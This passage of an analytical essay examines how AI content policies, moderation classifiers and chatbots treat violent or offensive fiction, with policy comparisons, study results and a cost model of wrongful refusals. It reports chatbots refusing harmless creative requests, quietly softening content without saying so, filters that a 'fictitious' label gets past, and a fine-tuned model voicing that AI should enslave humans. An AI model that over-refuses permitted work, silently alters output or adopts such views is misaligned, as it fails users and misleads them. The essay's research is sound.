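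Variant (b), which names a living neighbour and his street, exposes a gap in OpenAI's rules. OpenAI forbids its models to answer requests for private information about people, so a model shouldn't look up where the neighbour lives. But this user has already supplied the street. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model rightly extracts names and phone numbers from an alumni directory that the user has uploaded. Writing a new verse isn't a transformation of that kind, but a model could easily reason that the verse would tell the user nothing new, and overlook the strangers who hear it.

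The rule against abuse doesn't clearly protect the neighbour either. It is only a default, so users can override it with explicit instructions that break no other rule. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding professor asks the model to insult him, so he has agreed to the joke in a way the neighbour hasn't. The Spec should distinguish between these cases, and its privacy rule should cover what a text would reveal to its audience.

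| Request | Rule that matters most | Likely result under the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A purely fictional boast | No rule forbids it, and art may include even extreme gore | Write it |
| (b) The neighbour's name and street | Privacy and abuse, though neither clearly applies | Uncertain |
| (c) How the boaster made his gun | Dangerous instructions, with no exception for art | Write the boast without the method |
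| (d) A verse to send to "someone" | Assume the best intentions | Write it |
| (d) A verse to frighten a debtor | Illicit behaviour | Refuse |
| A translation of a finished verse that includes the method | Transformation of the user's own text | Translate it without correcting or completing the method |

The evidence on harm supports the result for (c). The result for (b) depends too much on luck. The model will leave out the street if it happens to consider the neighbour, but the Spec contains no clear instruction to do so.

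### Stricter rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. Models should put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage them to seek support offline, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what to expect.

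The main change for fiction is that OpenAI wants its models to refuse immersive sexual or violent role-play with teenagers. According to CDO Magazine, models should avoid such role-play in the first person even when it isn't graphic, and the limits apply even if the user calls the request "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". So a model that might play a murderer in a story for an adult should refuse to do so for a 14-year-old.

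Role-play deserves different treatment from stories because it is personal and open-ended. A boy who reads about a murderer can see the whole plot and put the book down, but a chatbot playing the murderer answers him directly for as long as he keeps typing, and he helps decide what happens next. First-person narration, however, is a poor guide to whether a text is immersive. The boaster in the verse, Huck and Browning's duke all say "I", and a teenager who asks for a verse wants something to read or perform. A model that applied the role-play rule to every first-person narrator would prevent teenagers from using it to write dramatic monologues, which English teachers often set as homework.

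OpenAI's rules for teenagers became stricter in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with under-18s or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI presumably means language addressed to the user, since a ban on all romantic language would make it hard to help teenagers with *Romeo and Juliet*.

These rules can also affect adults. ChatGPT moves users to the teen version if it estimates that they are under 18. In December 2025, OpenAI said that it would also default to teen protections when it wasn't confident of someone's age, and would let adults verify theirs. A novelist who gets an unexpectedly tame chapter may therefore need to verify her age.

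On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on violent content. Rijo reported that teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, the restriction applies even to a question that "appears harmless". The company has therefore largely given up trying to judge intent when teenagers ask about weapons. A young writer loses little if she can still get the scene without the practical details, but she would lose more if the model refused to put a gun in the story at all.

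ChatGPT will give adults less detail about past mass attacks, which could make it harder to research a novel about a real one. It will also be able to end chats in which someone appears to fixate on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A crime writer can spend months on a single murder, so the system will need to look at what she is fixated on to avoid cutting her off. A writer usually asks about several characters and revises the same chapter, whereas someone planning an attack is more likely to ask about a real person's movements.

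### What other developers ask

*SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their makers' published rules, contrasts OpenAI's detailed guidelines with Anthropic's practice of training its models on a "constitution" of principles. For fiction, this means OpenAI has to list the contexts in which a model may write something offensive, and can accidentally leave one out. Anthropic's instruction to weigh creative value against possible misuse covers every genre but makes the model's response harder to predict.

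Anthropic also has a usage policy for its customers. The September 2025 version forbids them to use Claude to incite, facilitate or promote violent extremism or hateful behaviour. It is stricter about sex, forbidding even the depiction of a sex act. A novelist may therefore use Claude to write a fascist character's speech, provided that the speech doesn't promote real extremism, but not to write a scene that depicts a sex act.

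The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bars content that facilitates hatred, violence or sexually explicit material. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. This is the broadest exception for art in any of these documents, but writers can't rely on it because Google doesn't commit to applying it.

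Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 for anyone to download. The model's acceptable use policy bars content intended to incite or promote violence and makes no exception for art. A novelist who depicts violence arguably doesn't need one, because she doesn't intend to promote it. But the rule is harder for software to apply than for a court, because the software can't question her about her intent.

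The instructions xAI published for its chatbot Grok in late 2025 are the most permissive about sex, with no restrictions on fictional sexual content involving adults, even when it has dark or violent themes. Under the same instructions, Grok should not give overly realistic or specific help with crime during role-play, which is a good rule for the gun-maker's verse.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes definitions of hazards for testing chatbots. Meta reproduced a version of them in 2024 for its classifier Llama Guard 3. Under these definitions, a response about violent crime fails if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" such a crime, whereas any response that contains erotica fails.

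| Rules | Is endorsement the test for violence or hate? | Do they make an exception for art? | What happens to the purely fictional boast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly, since content that aids extremism also fails | For erotica and gore, but not for hate or extremism | Allowed |
| Anthropic | Partly, since customers may not promote or facilitate either | The constitution weighs creative value, but the usage policy has no exception for explicit sex | Allowed |
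| Google | No, the policy asks what the content facilitates | Yes, at Google's discretion | Allowed |
| Meta | Partly, since the user must not intend to promote violence | No | Allowed if the user has no such intent |
| xAI | No, the instructions ask about help with crime | For sexual fiction about adults | Allowed |
| MLCommons | Partly, since enabling or encouraging a crime also fails | Not in the definitions | Passes, unless a grader mistakes the boaster's pride for endorsement |

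None of these documents explains whether "endorse" and "promote" refer to the character or the work. A novelist can usually assume they refer to the work, because otherwise almost any convincing villain would break the rules. The ambiguity is more serious in a benchmark, where a grader may see a single verse without context. If the grader attributes the speaker's boasts to the model, the verse counts as a failure, and a developer who wants a better score has a reason to train the model not to write such verses.

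## How models and moderation classifiers perform on creative text

A rule about villains or gun-makers is useful only if software can apply it. Classifiers apply such rules to existing text, and chatbots apply them as they write. Both learn mostly from examples, so their mistakes on creative work depend heavily on what those examples contained.

### How a classifier scores a text

To build a classifier, a developer collects thousands of texts, pays people to label each one harmful or harmless, and trains a program to predict the labels. The program then scores each new text, usually between 0 and 1, and the system flags any text that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless short stories.

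The simplest classifiers add up a weight for each word. Suppose one starts every text at −3 and has learned to add 2 for "shot" and 2.5 for "killed", because those words were common in texts that people labelled harmful. It then converts the total, x, into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)). "My brother was shot and killed last night" has a total of 1.5 and scores 0.82. The couplet about the man left on the kerb contains neither word, so its total stays at −3 and it scores 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the message about the brother's death and passes the couplet, in which a killer boasts. Passing the couplet is right if it is a song lyric, but the classifier would also pass it if someone texted it to a debtor as a threat.

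Modern classifiers are language models, which interpret each word from the words around it and can tell shooting a man from shooting a film. But they still learn whatever best separates the texts labelled harmful from the rest. If slurs in the training data appeared mostly in abuse, the model may treat any slur as abuse. Harmless writing often uses the same words as harmful writing. Journalists quote threats to report them, satirists imitate the people they mock, and novelists write murderers who talk about murder.

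Harmful messages can consist entirely of harmless words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It is a warning sign of grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but it may be about a surprise present if the child's older sister sends it. No classifier could separate the two cases without information about the sender.

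### Quoted hate and reclaimed slurs

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) measured part of this problem with 3,728 short sentences, some clearly hateful and others harmless but similar, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". The researchers wrote the sentences and dropped any whose labels their annotators disputed. They tested two research models and two commercial ones, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the share of sentences each system classified correctly.

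| What the sentence does | Correct label | Two research models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens a group directly | Hateful | 87.2% and 75.9% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Quotes hate speech to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6% and 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Uses a slur that a group has reclaimed | Not hateful | 39.5% and 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Swears without abusing anyone | Not hateful | 99.0% and 100% | 98.0% | 100% |

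Three of the four systems misjudged most of the sentences condemning hate speech, so they would have flagged people for objecting to it. SiftNinja did much better on these, but it seldom flagged sentences without a slur and missed more than 95% of the direct threats. All four handled swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because harmless swearing was common enough in the training data for the models to learn it, whereas friendly uses of slurs were not.

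Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, as in a quotation. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić and colleagues found that recent language models still confused the two, and so flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or misinformation. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors. But Gligorić and colleagues acknowledged that people can also use quotation to disguise harmful speech.

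These tests are a limited guide to how systems handle art. The sentences in *HateCheck* average about nine words, and a reader needs no context to judge them. Röttger and colleagues also left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. That was reasonable, since a test needs agreed answers, but it means a system could get full marks and still judge satire very badly.

### Dialect in lyrics and dialogue

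Classifiers also mistake some dialects for abuse, which matters for rap lyrics and for dialogue in novels. Sabadin and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The people who labelled the data caused part of this bias. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias in every classifier.

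Dias Oliva and colleagues found in 2021 that a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The queens used mock insults to be friendly and to prepare each other for real hostility, but the software scored the insults as if they were sincere.

The bias persisted after 2019. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular open model, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as standard American English. That gap can lead to censorship. If a remark scores 0.3 in standard English and 0.54 in African American English, a platform that removes everything above 0.5 will delete only the second version, even though the policy looks fair because the threshold is the same for everyone.

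Dialect also affects what chatbots write. Developers train them partly with reward models, which score possible answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English and were about 4% less accurate at predicting which answers people would prefer when the text was in that dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six language models all preferred to continue African American English text in standard English. The dialect's grammar triggered this preference more strongly than its other features did. If a songwriter asks one of these models for a second verse to a song in African American English, the model may write it in standard English.

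Newer moderation systems still fall short of people. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models (language models built for moderation). They measured how reliably each system ranked harmful texts above similar-looking harmless ones, and compared the results with native speakers' accuracy. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language combinations. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters.

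Sabadin and colleagues argue that a system should look at what a message does, such as demanding money or secrecy, rather than how it is worded. The idea is promising for fiction, because a character who demands money from another character is not demanding it from the reader. But they have not tested whether a system built this way would make fewer mistakes.

### A song dataset that counts depiction as harm

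Direct tests on songs and stories appear to be rare. Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, note that most data for detecting toxic language comes from social media and that lyrics are underrepresented. They had four native speakers label 2,396 half-minute clips from 397 Punjabi songs. Of these, 705 clips (about 29%) were labeled toxic, most often for violence.

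The dataset's definition of violence includes lyrics that describe killing, shooting or beating. The labels don't indicate whether the singer is playing a character or whether the song presents that character approvingly, so almost any murder ballad would count as toxic. A half-minute clip also can't show how the song ends. When annotators split two to two, Kaur and colleagues chose the toxic label as the more cautious option. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to detect depictions of violence, which would be useful for warning parents about a song but a poor basis for removing it.

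The annotators also rated how severe each toxic clip was. The highest rating covers incitement and named targets, which can put someone in danger, but also explicit violence and graphic content, which usually don't. A platform that wanted to find dangerous songs would need to separate these. Some labels would still be unreliable. Agreement between annotators was 0.65 on whether a clip was toxic and only 0.50 on whether it referred to gangs, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

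### Harmless stories that chatbots refuse

Current chatbots still refuse some plainly harmless creative requests. Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026), in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, asked a range of recent models to design interactive stories, in which the audience influences the plot. The tasks included dialogue, puzzles, maps and complete games. OpenAI's image generator refused to make a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four prompts as "violative cyber content", and went on refusing when the researchers tried again. Two were for puzzles, one for game rules and one for a plot.

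Some of the refusals in the benchmark disappeared when the researchers repeated the request. Others disappeared only after they added that the content was fictitious. It is worrying that such a label changes a safety filter's response, because anybody can add one and the tasks were just as harmless without it.

A few models declined for a different reason. When asked about a character's childhood fear of bananas, one replied that it didn't recognize the game and would not make things up. It had treated a request for fiction as a factual question. Telling the models that they were narrative designers solved the problem. A creative frame can therefore be used honestly, to tell the model that invention is welcome.

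Koenitz and colleagues describe these refusals but do not calculate how often they happened, and Fable 5 still came second in their ranking. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that false positives on fiction persist in 2026, but not that they are common.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, calculated refusal and flagging rates, though for factual text. Every two weeks, they asked chatbots to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can use to screen text, flagged 2.4%. More than four-fifths of the flagged pages were flagged at least partly for violence, including many that merely described television police dramas. An earlier audit, which Dai and colleagues cite, found the endpoint too strict about television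 violence, judging by the programmes' age ratings.

GPT-4.1's refusal rate also changed quickly, rising from 20% to 60% within two weeks in August 2025 for pages about Israel's global image. Its answers to identical requests varied too. It had not previously refused the page on anti-abortion movements, but it refused 75 times when Dai and colleagues submitted the page another 100 times. A single test can therefore be misleading, and a novelist who gets a refusal should probably try again before rewriting the scene.

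### What models say they will refuse

Models often differ in their stated policies on the same kind of harm. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to state their policies on 45 kinds of harm, including whether a fictional setting would change the answer. GPT-4.1's stated policies depended on both the circumstances and the framing for 71% of the categories, while Llama 3.3's stated policy was to refuse without exception in 80% of them. All four models' stated rules were of the same type in only five categories.

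Mittal then gave the models harmful prompts and harmless ones designed to look toxic. The last column of the table shows how often each model's behaviour matched the policy it had stated, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless but alarming prompts refused | Match with its stated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 48% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 87% | 0.29 |
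| Llama 3.3 | 56% | 30% | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 94% | 100% | 0.80 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the harmless prompts more often than the harmful ones. OpenAI's o4-mini looks the safest and most consistent, but it refused every harmless prompt. Models would do much better on ordinary requests, because these prompts were meant to be confusing. The results still suggest that some models react more to alarming words, which are common in a crime writer's requests, than to what the user would get from the answer.

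The study shows that a novelist shouldn't rely on a chatbot's description of its own rules, but it doesn't show whether calling a request fiction would have changed what the models did. Mittal recorded what the models said about fictional settings, but scored the harmful prompts as if none of them had one.

### How a refusal is worded

A mistaken refusal can also insult the user. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and studied the wording of their refusals. In 70% of refusals, the model gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request would do. Only 6% cited the developer's policy, and 23% gave no reason. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 4% or lower.

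Moral disapproval may be an appropriate response to someone who asks where to stab a person. One model's reply in the study also urged that user to see a mental health professional if he was having thoughts of harming others. The prompts were not creative requests, so Li and colleagues don't show how models respond to novelists. But if a model misclassifies a novelist's murder scene as a real plan, its reply may well use the same language. The models' refusals seldom cited policy, so they may also omit it when it is the real reason for refusing, as with explicit love scenes.

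For *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot to refuse ordinary requests, such as connecting two paragraphs in one plot, and asked 22 creative writers what they thought of it. The chatbot sometimes cited the limits of AI, sometimes said it was wrong to ask a machine for this, and sometimes suggested an activity instead, such as visiting a new café. The researchers also varied its tone, from romantic to critical.

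No style of refusal suited every writer. Their reactions depended on what stage of the work they had reached, what they believed about good writing and whether they saw the chatbot as a tool or something more like a partner. In a preliminary study with eight writers, one said that a refusal was more acceptable with a reasonable explanation, and gentler if the chatbot first asked about the writer's motives. These writers knew they were testing a chatbot that refused requests, and nobody was accusing them of planning a crime, so their answers are weak evidence of how writers feel when a safety filter rejects their work. But the answers suggest that no polite wording would make a wrong refusal harmless.

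### Judging the answer instead of the request

Older safety training taught a model to look at a request and either answer it in full or refuse. That is a bad choice for the gun-maker's verse, because the request asks for something dangerous and something harmless at once. In August 2025, OpenAI described another method, called safe completions, which it had used to train GPT-5. During training, a grader scores each answer for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is one score multiplied by the other. With invented scores, three possible answers to the request for the verse might come out like this:

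| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verse that explains how to build the gun | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A proud verse that leaves out the method | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero however helpful it is, and a refusal scores low if a safe answer would have been useful. The model therefore learns to write safe, useful answers regardless of who is asking.

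In OpenAI's own tests, the method made the model both safer and more helpful, especially for requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The lower refusal rate that Dai and colleagues measured for GPT-5 is consistent with this, although GPT-5 differed from GPT-4.1 in many other ways. Other developers' models now sometimes do something similar. In 39% of the refusals that Li and colleagues studied, the model then offered a safer alternative.

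Dai and colleagues object that models sometimes swap or cut content while appearing to do what the user asked. They call this deceptive, and their refusal rates don't include it. This is a serious problem for fiction. A novelist who gets a refusal knows she has to write the scene herself, but one who gets a quietly softened scene may think it is the best the model can do. The model can easily prevent this by adding a sentence saying what it left out.

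Judging a model's answer also works better for detecting harmful instructions than harmful attitudes. A grader can check whether a verse contains a method for causing harm, but it is harder to decide whether a fascist's speech in a novel is harmful. A grader that mistakes the speech for an endorsement of fascism will give a persuasive speech a low safety score, and a model trained on those scores would learn to write weak speeches.

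### Villains who only shout

Some models write unconvincing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang et al., 2025) tested 18 models on playing 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a description of the character and the scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another language model then scored each performance, which started with five points and lost half a point for each point of inconsistency, plus a little more for the worst lapse. Longer performances earned a small bonus.

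| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Most of the decline came between flawed heroes and egoists, so selfishness lowered the models' scores more than the further step to outright malice did. The models lost the most points on villains who were hypocritical, deceitful or selfish, and did much better on some violent characters, including Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*.

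In one scene, a scheming queen tries to charm her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her call him an "arrogant fool", and he threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, wrote a wary exchange of hints and smiles, and lost half as many points. Most of these models would probably fail to write the duke in Browning's "My Last Duchess", because he never raises his voice. A villain who shouts is no safer than a quiet one, since he produces more insults and threats, and readers learn less from him about how manipulative people get their way.

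Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. That is plausible, and the two Claude models they single out as strongly safety-trained came tenth and sixteenth of 18 at playing villains. But they didn't compare the same model with and without safety training, and Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, which they don't describe as unusually cautious, took the two lowest places. Subtle characters may also just be harder to write than brawlers, for people as well as models. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

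A developer who trains a model to write more convincing villains might worry that it will start to behave like them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with code. They trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, saying for example that AI should enslave humans, and about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were similarly bad. In a control condition, where the users had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model showed almost none of this wider misbehaviour. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference must have come from whether the request implied that the assistant was deceiving users or helping a teacher. The experiment didn't involve fiction and doesn't prove that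 training on villains is safe, but it suggests that a developer who tries it should include the novelist's request in each training example along with the villain's speech.

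## Who bears the cost of each kind of mistake

No filter can catch every real threat without also blocking some murder stories, so AI companies have to decide how many novelists they are willing to refuse to prevent one harm. Most of the people affected by that decision have no say in it.

### How sure a system should be before it restricts

Suppose a system estimates that a request has probability p of being harmful. If it refuses, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. If it complies, it makes a mistake with probability p, and that costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative. Refusing has the lower expected cost when:

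(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for refusing depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If missing a harmful request is 50 times as bad as refusing an honest writer, the system should refuse whenever the probability that a request is harmful is above 1/51, or about 2%. For requests right at that threshold, it refuses 50 honest people for every harmful one.

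| How bad a missed harm is, compared with a wrongful restriction | Restrict when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| One tenth as bad | 91% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 10 times as bad | 9.1% |
| 50 times as bad | 2.0% |
| 999 times as bad | 0.1% |

Anthropic tells Claude to decline some requests even if only one sender in a thousand means harm. Declining then disappoints 999 honest users for each harmful one it stops, so it makes sense if the harm is at least 999 times as bad as disappointing one honest user. That is plausible for a biological weapon but clearly not true of a rude limerick.

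C_FN should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If everyone who wants a certain lock-picking trick can find it in a library book, refusing to put it in a heist story prevents almost no harm, even if burglary does a lot of harm overall. The same goes for a request that the user could take to another chatbot.

### A million requests for dark fiction

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests for dark fiction, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 999,000 would stop 900 harmful requests and miss 100, but it would also block 49,950 harmless ones.

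If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the filter does more damage than it prevents. Stopping 900 harms would justify 45,000 wrongful refusals, but the filter makes 49,950. Only about 1.8% of the requests it blocks are harmful, just under the 2% threshold. To break even, a missed harm would have to be 55.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

All these figures are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result. If the filter wrongly blocked 4% of honest requests instead of 5%, it would break even at 44.4 to 1. Nobody can measure the badness of a missed harm precisely enough to choose between 44 and 55. But a developer who reports only that a filter catches 90% of harmful requests has left out the share of honest requests it wrongly blocks, which readers need to judge whether the filter is worth using.

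The threshold also applies to a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Developers often train classifiers on text with a much higher share of harmful content than users send. If half the training texts were harmful, a score of 0.95 may mean a 95% chance of harm in a similar mixture. Among these million requests, where honest requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, the same score would mean a chance of only about 1.9%. A developer who treated the score as the probability of harm would block requests with that score, even though most of them would be honest.

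The 1,000 harmful requests also differ in how much harm they could do. Most might come from people trying to humiliate a classmate, and one might come from someone trying to get a working weapon design. A single ratio for all of them would make the chatbot too strict about insults and too lax about weapons, so a developer needs a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

### Partial help as a third option

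So far the chatbot has had only two choices, but it can also write the gun-maker's verse and leave out the method. Suppose that partial help costs an honest writer a tenth as much as a refusal and still prevents 810 of the 900 harms. If the chatbot gives it to everyone the filter flags, the totals at 50 to 1 look like this, with one wrongful refusal as the unit of cost:

| Policy | Cost to honest writers | Cost of the harms that remain | Total |
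|---|---|---|---|
| Write everything | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Refuse flagged requests | 49,950 | 5,000 | 54,950 |
| Give partial help with flagged requests | 4,995 | 9,500 | 14,495 |

Partial help breaks even at about 6 to 1. Compared with a flat refusal, it lets through 90 more harms but spares honest writers the equivalent of 44,955 refusals. A flat refusal is therefore better only if a missed harm is more than 499.5 times as bad as refusing an honest writer. Some harms are that bad, and a developer should accept disappointing many thriller writers to prevent one.

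Sometimes the chatbot doesn't need the filter. If leaving out the method hurts a songwriter only a hundredth as much as a refusal would, the chatbot could leave it out for all million requests. Assuming this still stopped nine harms in ten, the total harm would be equivalent to 14,990 refusals, and nobody would have to guess which songwriters were lying.

The best evidence that partial help works is in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that introduced a method of rewarding safe, useful answers. An older model, o3, had learned to decide whether to refuse based on the user's apparent intent. It gave detailed figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when asked for the same information with the words "Tell me how". The information was equally dangerous both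 times, so at least one response was a mistake.

Yuan and colleagues then trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give the safe part of an answer. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the partial-help model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusing model's, and found the partial-help model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusing model in 30%. The partial-help model also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. If that carries over to fiction, partial help would reduce the average C_FN as well as the number of refusals. However, the reviewers weren't judging stories, and OpenAI was testing its own method.

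Counting partial help as only a tenth as bad for writers as a refusal may be optimistic. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people a range of chatbot responses and asked how they felt about them. Partial help lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. If partial help is half as bad for writers as a refusal, the total in the table rises to 34,475, which is still well below the other two totals.

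In that experiment, however, partial help meant a deliberately vague answer that didn't disclose that anything had been left out. Some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice the omission. A novelist will notice eventually, perhaps when her editor points out that the poisoner has become vague, and Dai and colleagues' complaint about quietly altered content applies here. Zheng and colleagues didn't test an answer that stated what was missing. People might like that less, but they could fill the gap themselves.

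Some requests have no safe part. If a user wants a verse to frighten a man who owes him money, a milder verse is still a threat. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a model so that it still refuses, but explains why and suggests something constructive. Here the chatbot could offer to write a firm letter asking for the money.

### The people who pay and the company that chooses

When a system wrongly flags an honest writer's work, she loses an afternoon, writes a tamer chapter or feels accused. This happens more often to writers in some genres and dialects, because classifiers misread African American English and mistake depictions of violence for threats. Readers also lose the books that writers abandon as a result, though they never know it.

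The victims of false negatives often never used the chatbot. A neighbour whose street appears in a verse, for example, gains nothing from it and may get unwanted visitors. In other cases the user is the victim, as Adam Raine's parents allege their son was.

The company sets the threshold but bears only part of the loss from either kind of mistake. Suppose a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the company bears half the loss from missed harms, through damages and bad publicity, but only a tenth of the loss from wrongful refusals, through cancelled subscriptions, then the ratio for the company is 250 to 1. It will refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.4%, although a threshold of 2% would be better overall.

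The company can also err by allowing too much. If victims can't sue, or never learn that a chatbot was involved, it might bear only a hundredth of the cost of missed harms. A missed harm would then cost it five times as much as refusing a harmless request, and it would let through requests with a 16% chance of being harmful to keep its customers happy.

### Why missed harms reach court and refusals don't

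On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states share lawyers and that the complaints contain large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told consumers, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They say ChatGPT promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged delusions. They also say users can easily get around some of its safeguards.

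These are consumer protection cases, so they are partly about what OpenAI promised (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida, which sued in June, has a consumer protection law that allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. This figure is not C_FN, because a violation of consumer law isn't the same as a missed threat. But a company's lawyers can multiply it by the number of violations, and they also know that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle child safety claims.

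*‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers. That is true, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI promised more safety than it delivered. The courts have not yet decided whether it did, and most of the alleged harms don't involve fiction.

No attorney general sues on behalf of novelists whom an AI system refuses to help. Each novelist has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and she may not know that the refusal was a mistake. The First Amendment doesn't oblige a company to write her chapter. The student in Marana who was suspended over an unsent email could sue because a public school had punished him. He would have had no grounds to sue if ChatGPT had merely declined to help with the email.

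In principle, American negligence law weighs both sides. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is careless for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Under that test, the burden of a stricter filter should include the stories it would block. But in practice, a jury hears from a grieving family, while the novelists' interests are represented only by a company trying to avoid paying damages. The jury also examines a single conversation that ended in a death, without seeing the thousands of similar ones that produced short stories.

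The lawsuits may still do good. A company that never paid for missed harms would have too little reason to prevent them, and novelists would lose nothing if ChatGPT became less flattering or stopped encouraging delusions. But a company can also reduce its legal risk by refusing more requests, which leaves other people worse off. Sixteen days after the states sued, OpenAI announced its ban on giving teenagers practical information about weapons. It may have planned the ban earlier, and the ban may be sensible for that age group, but liability encourages this kind of restriction.

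### Ten guilty men and one innocent

Courts have traditionally worried more about false positives. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a threshold of 91%, the first row of the table of thresholds. The filter for dark fiction fails Blackstone's standard, since it blocks about 500 honest writers for every harmful request it misses.

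Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, but he was writing about courts that could hang people. If an AI system refuses to write a novelist's scene, she has other ways to get it, so it is reasonable to accept many wrongful refusals to prevent one serious harm. Blackstone's ratio is more relevant when a company bans a user or calls the police.

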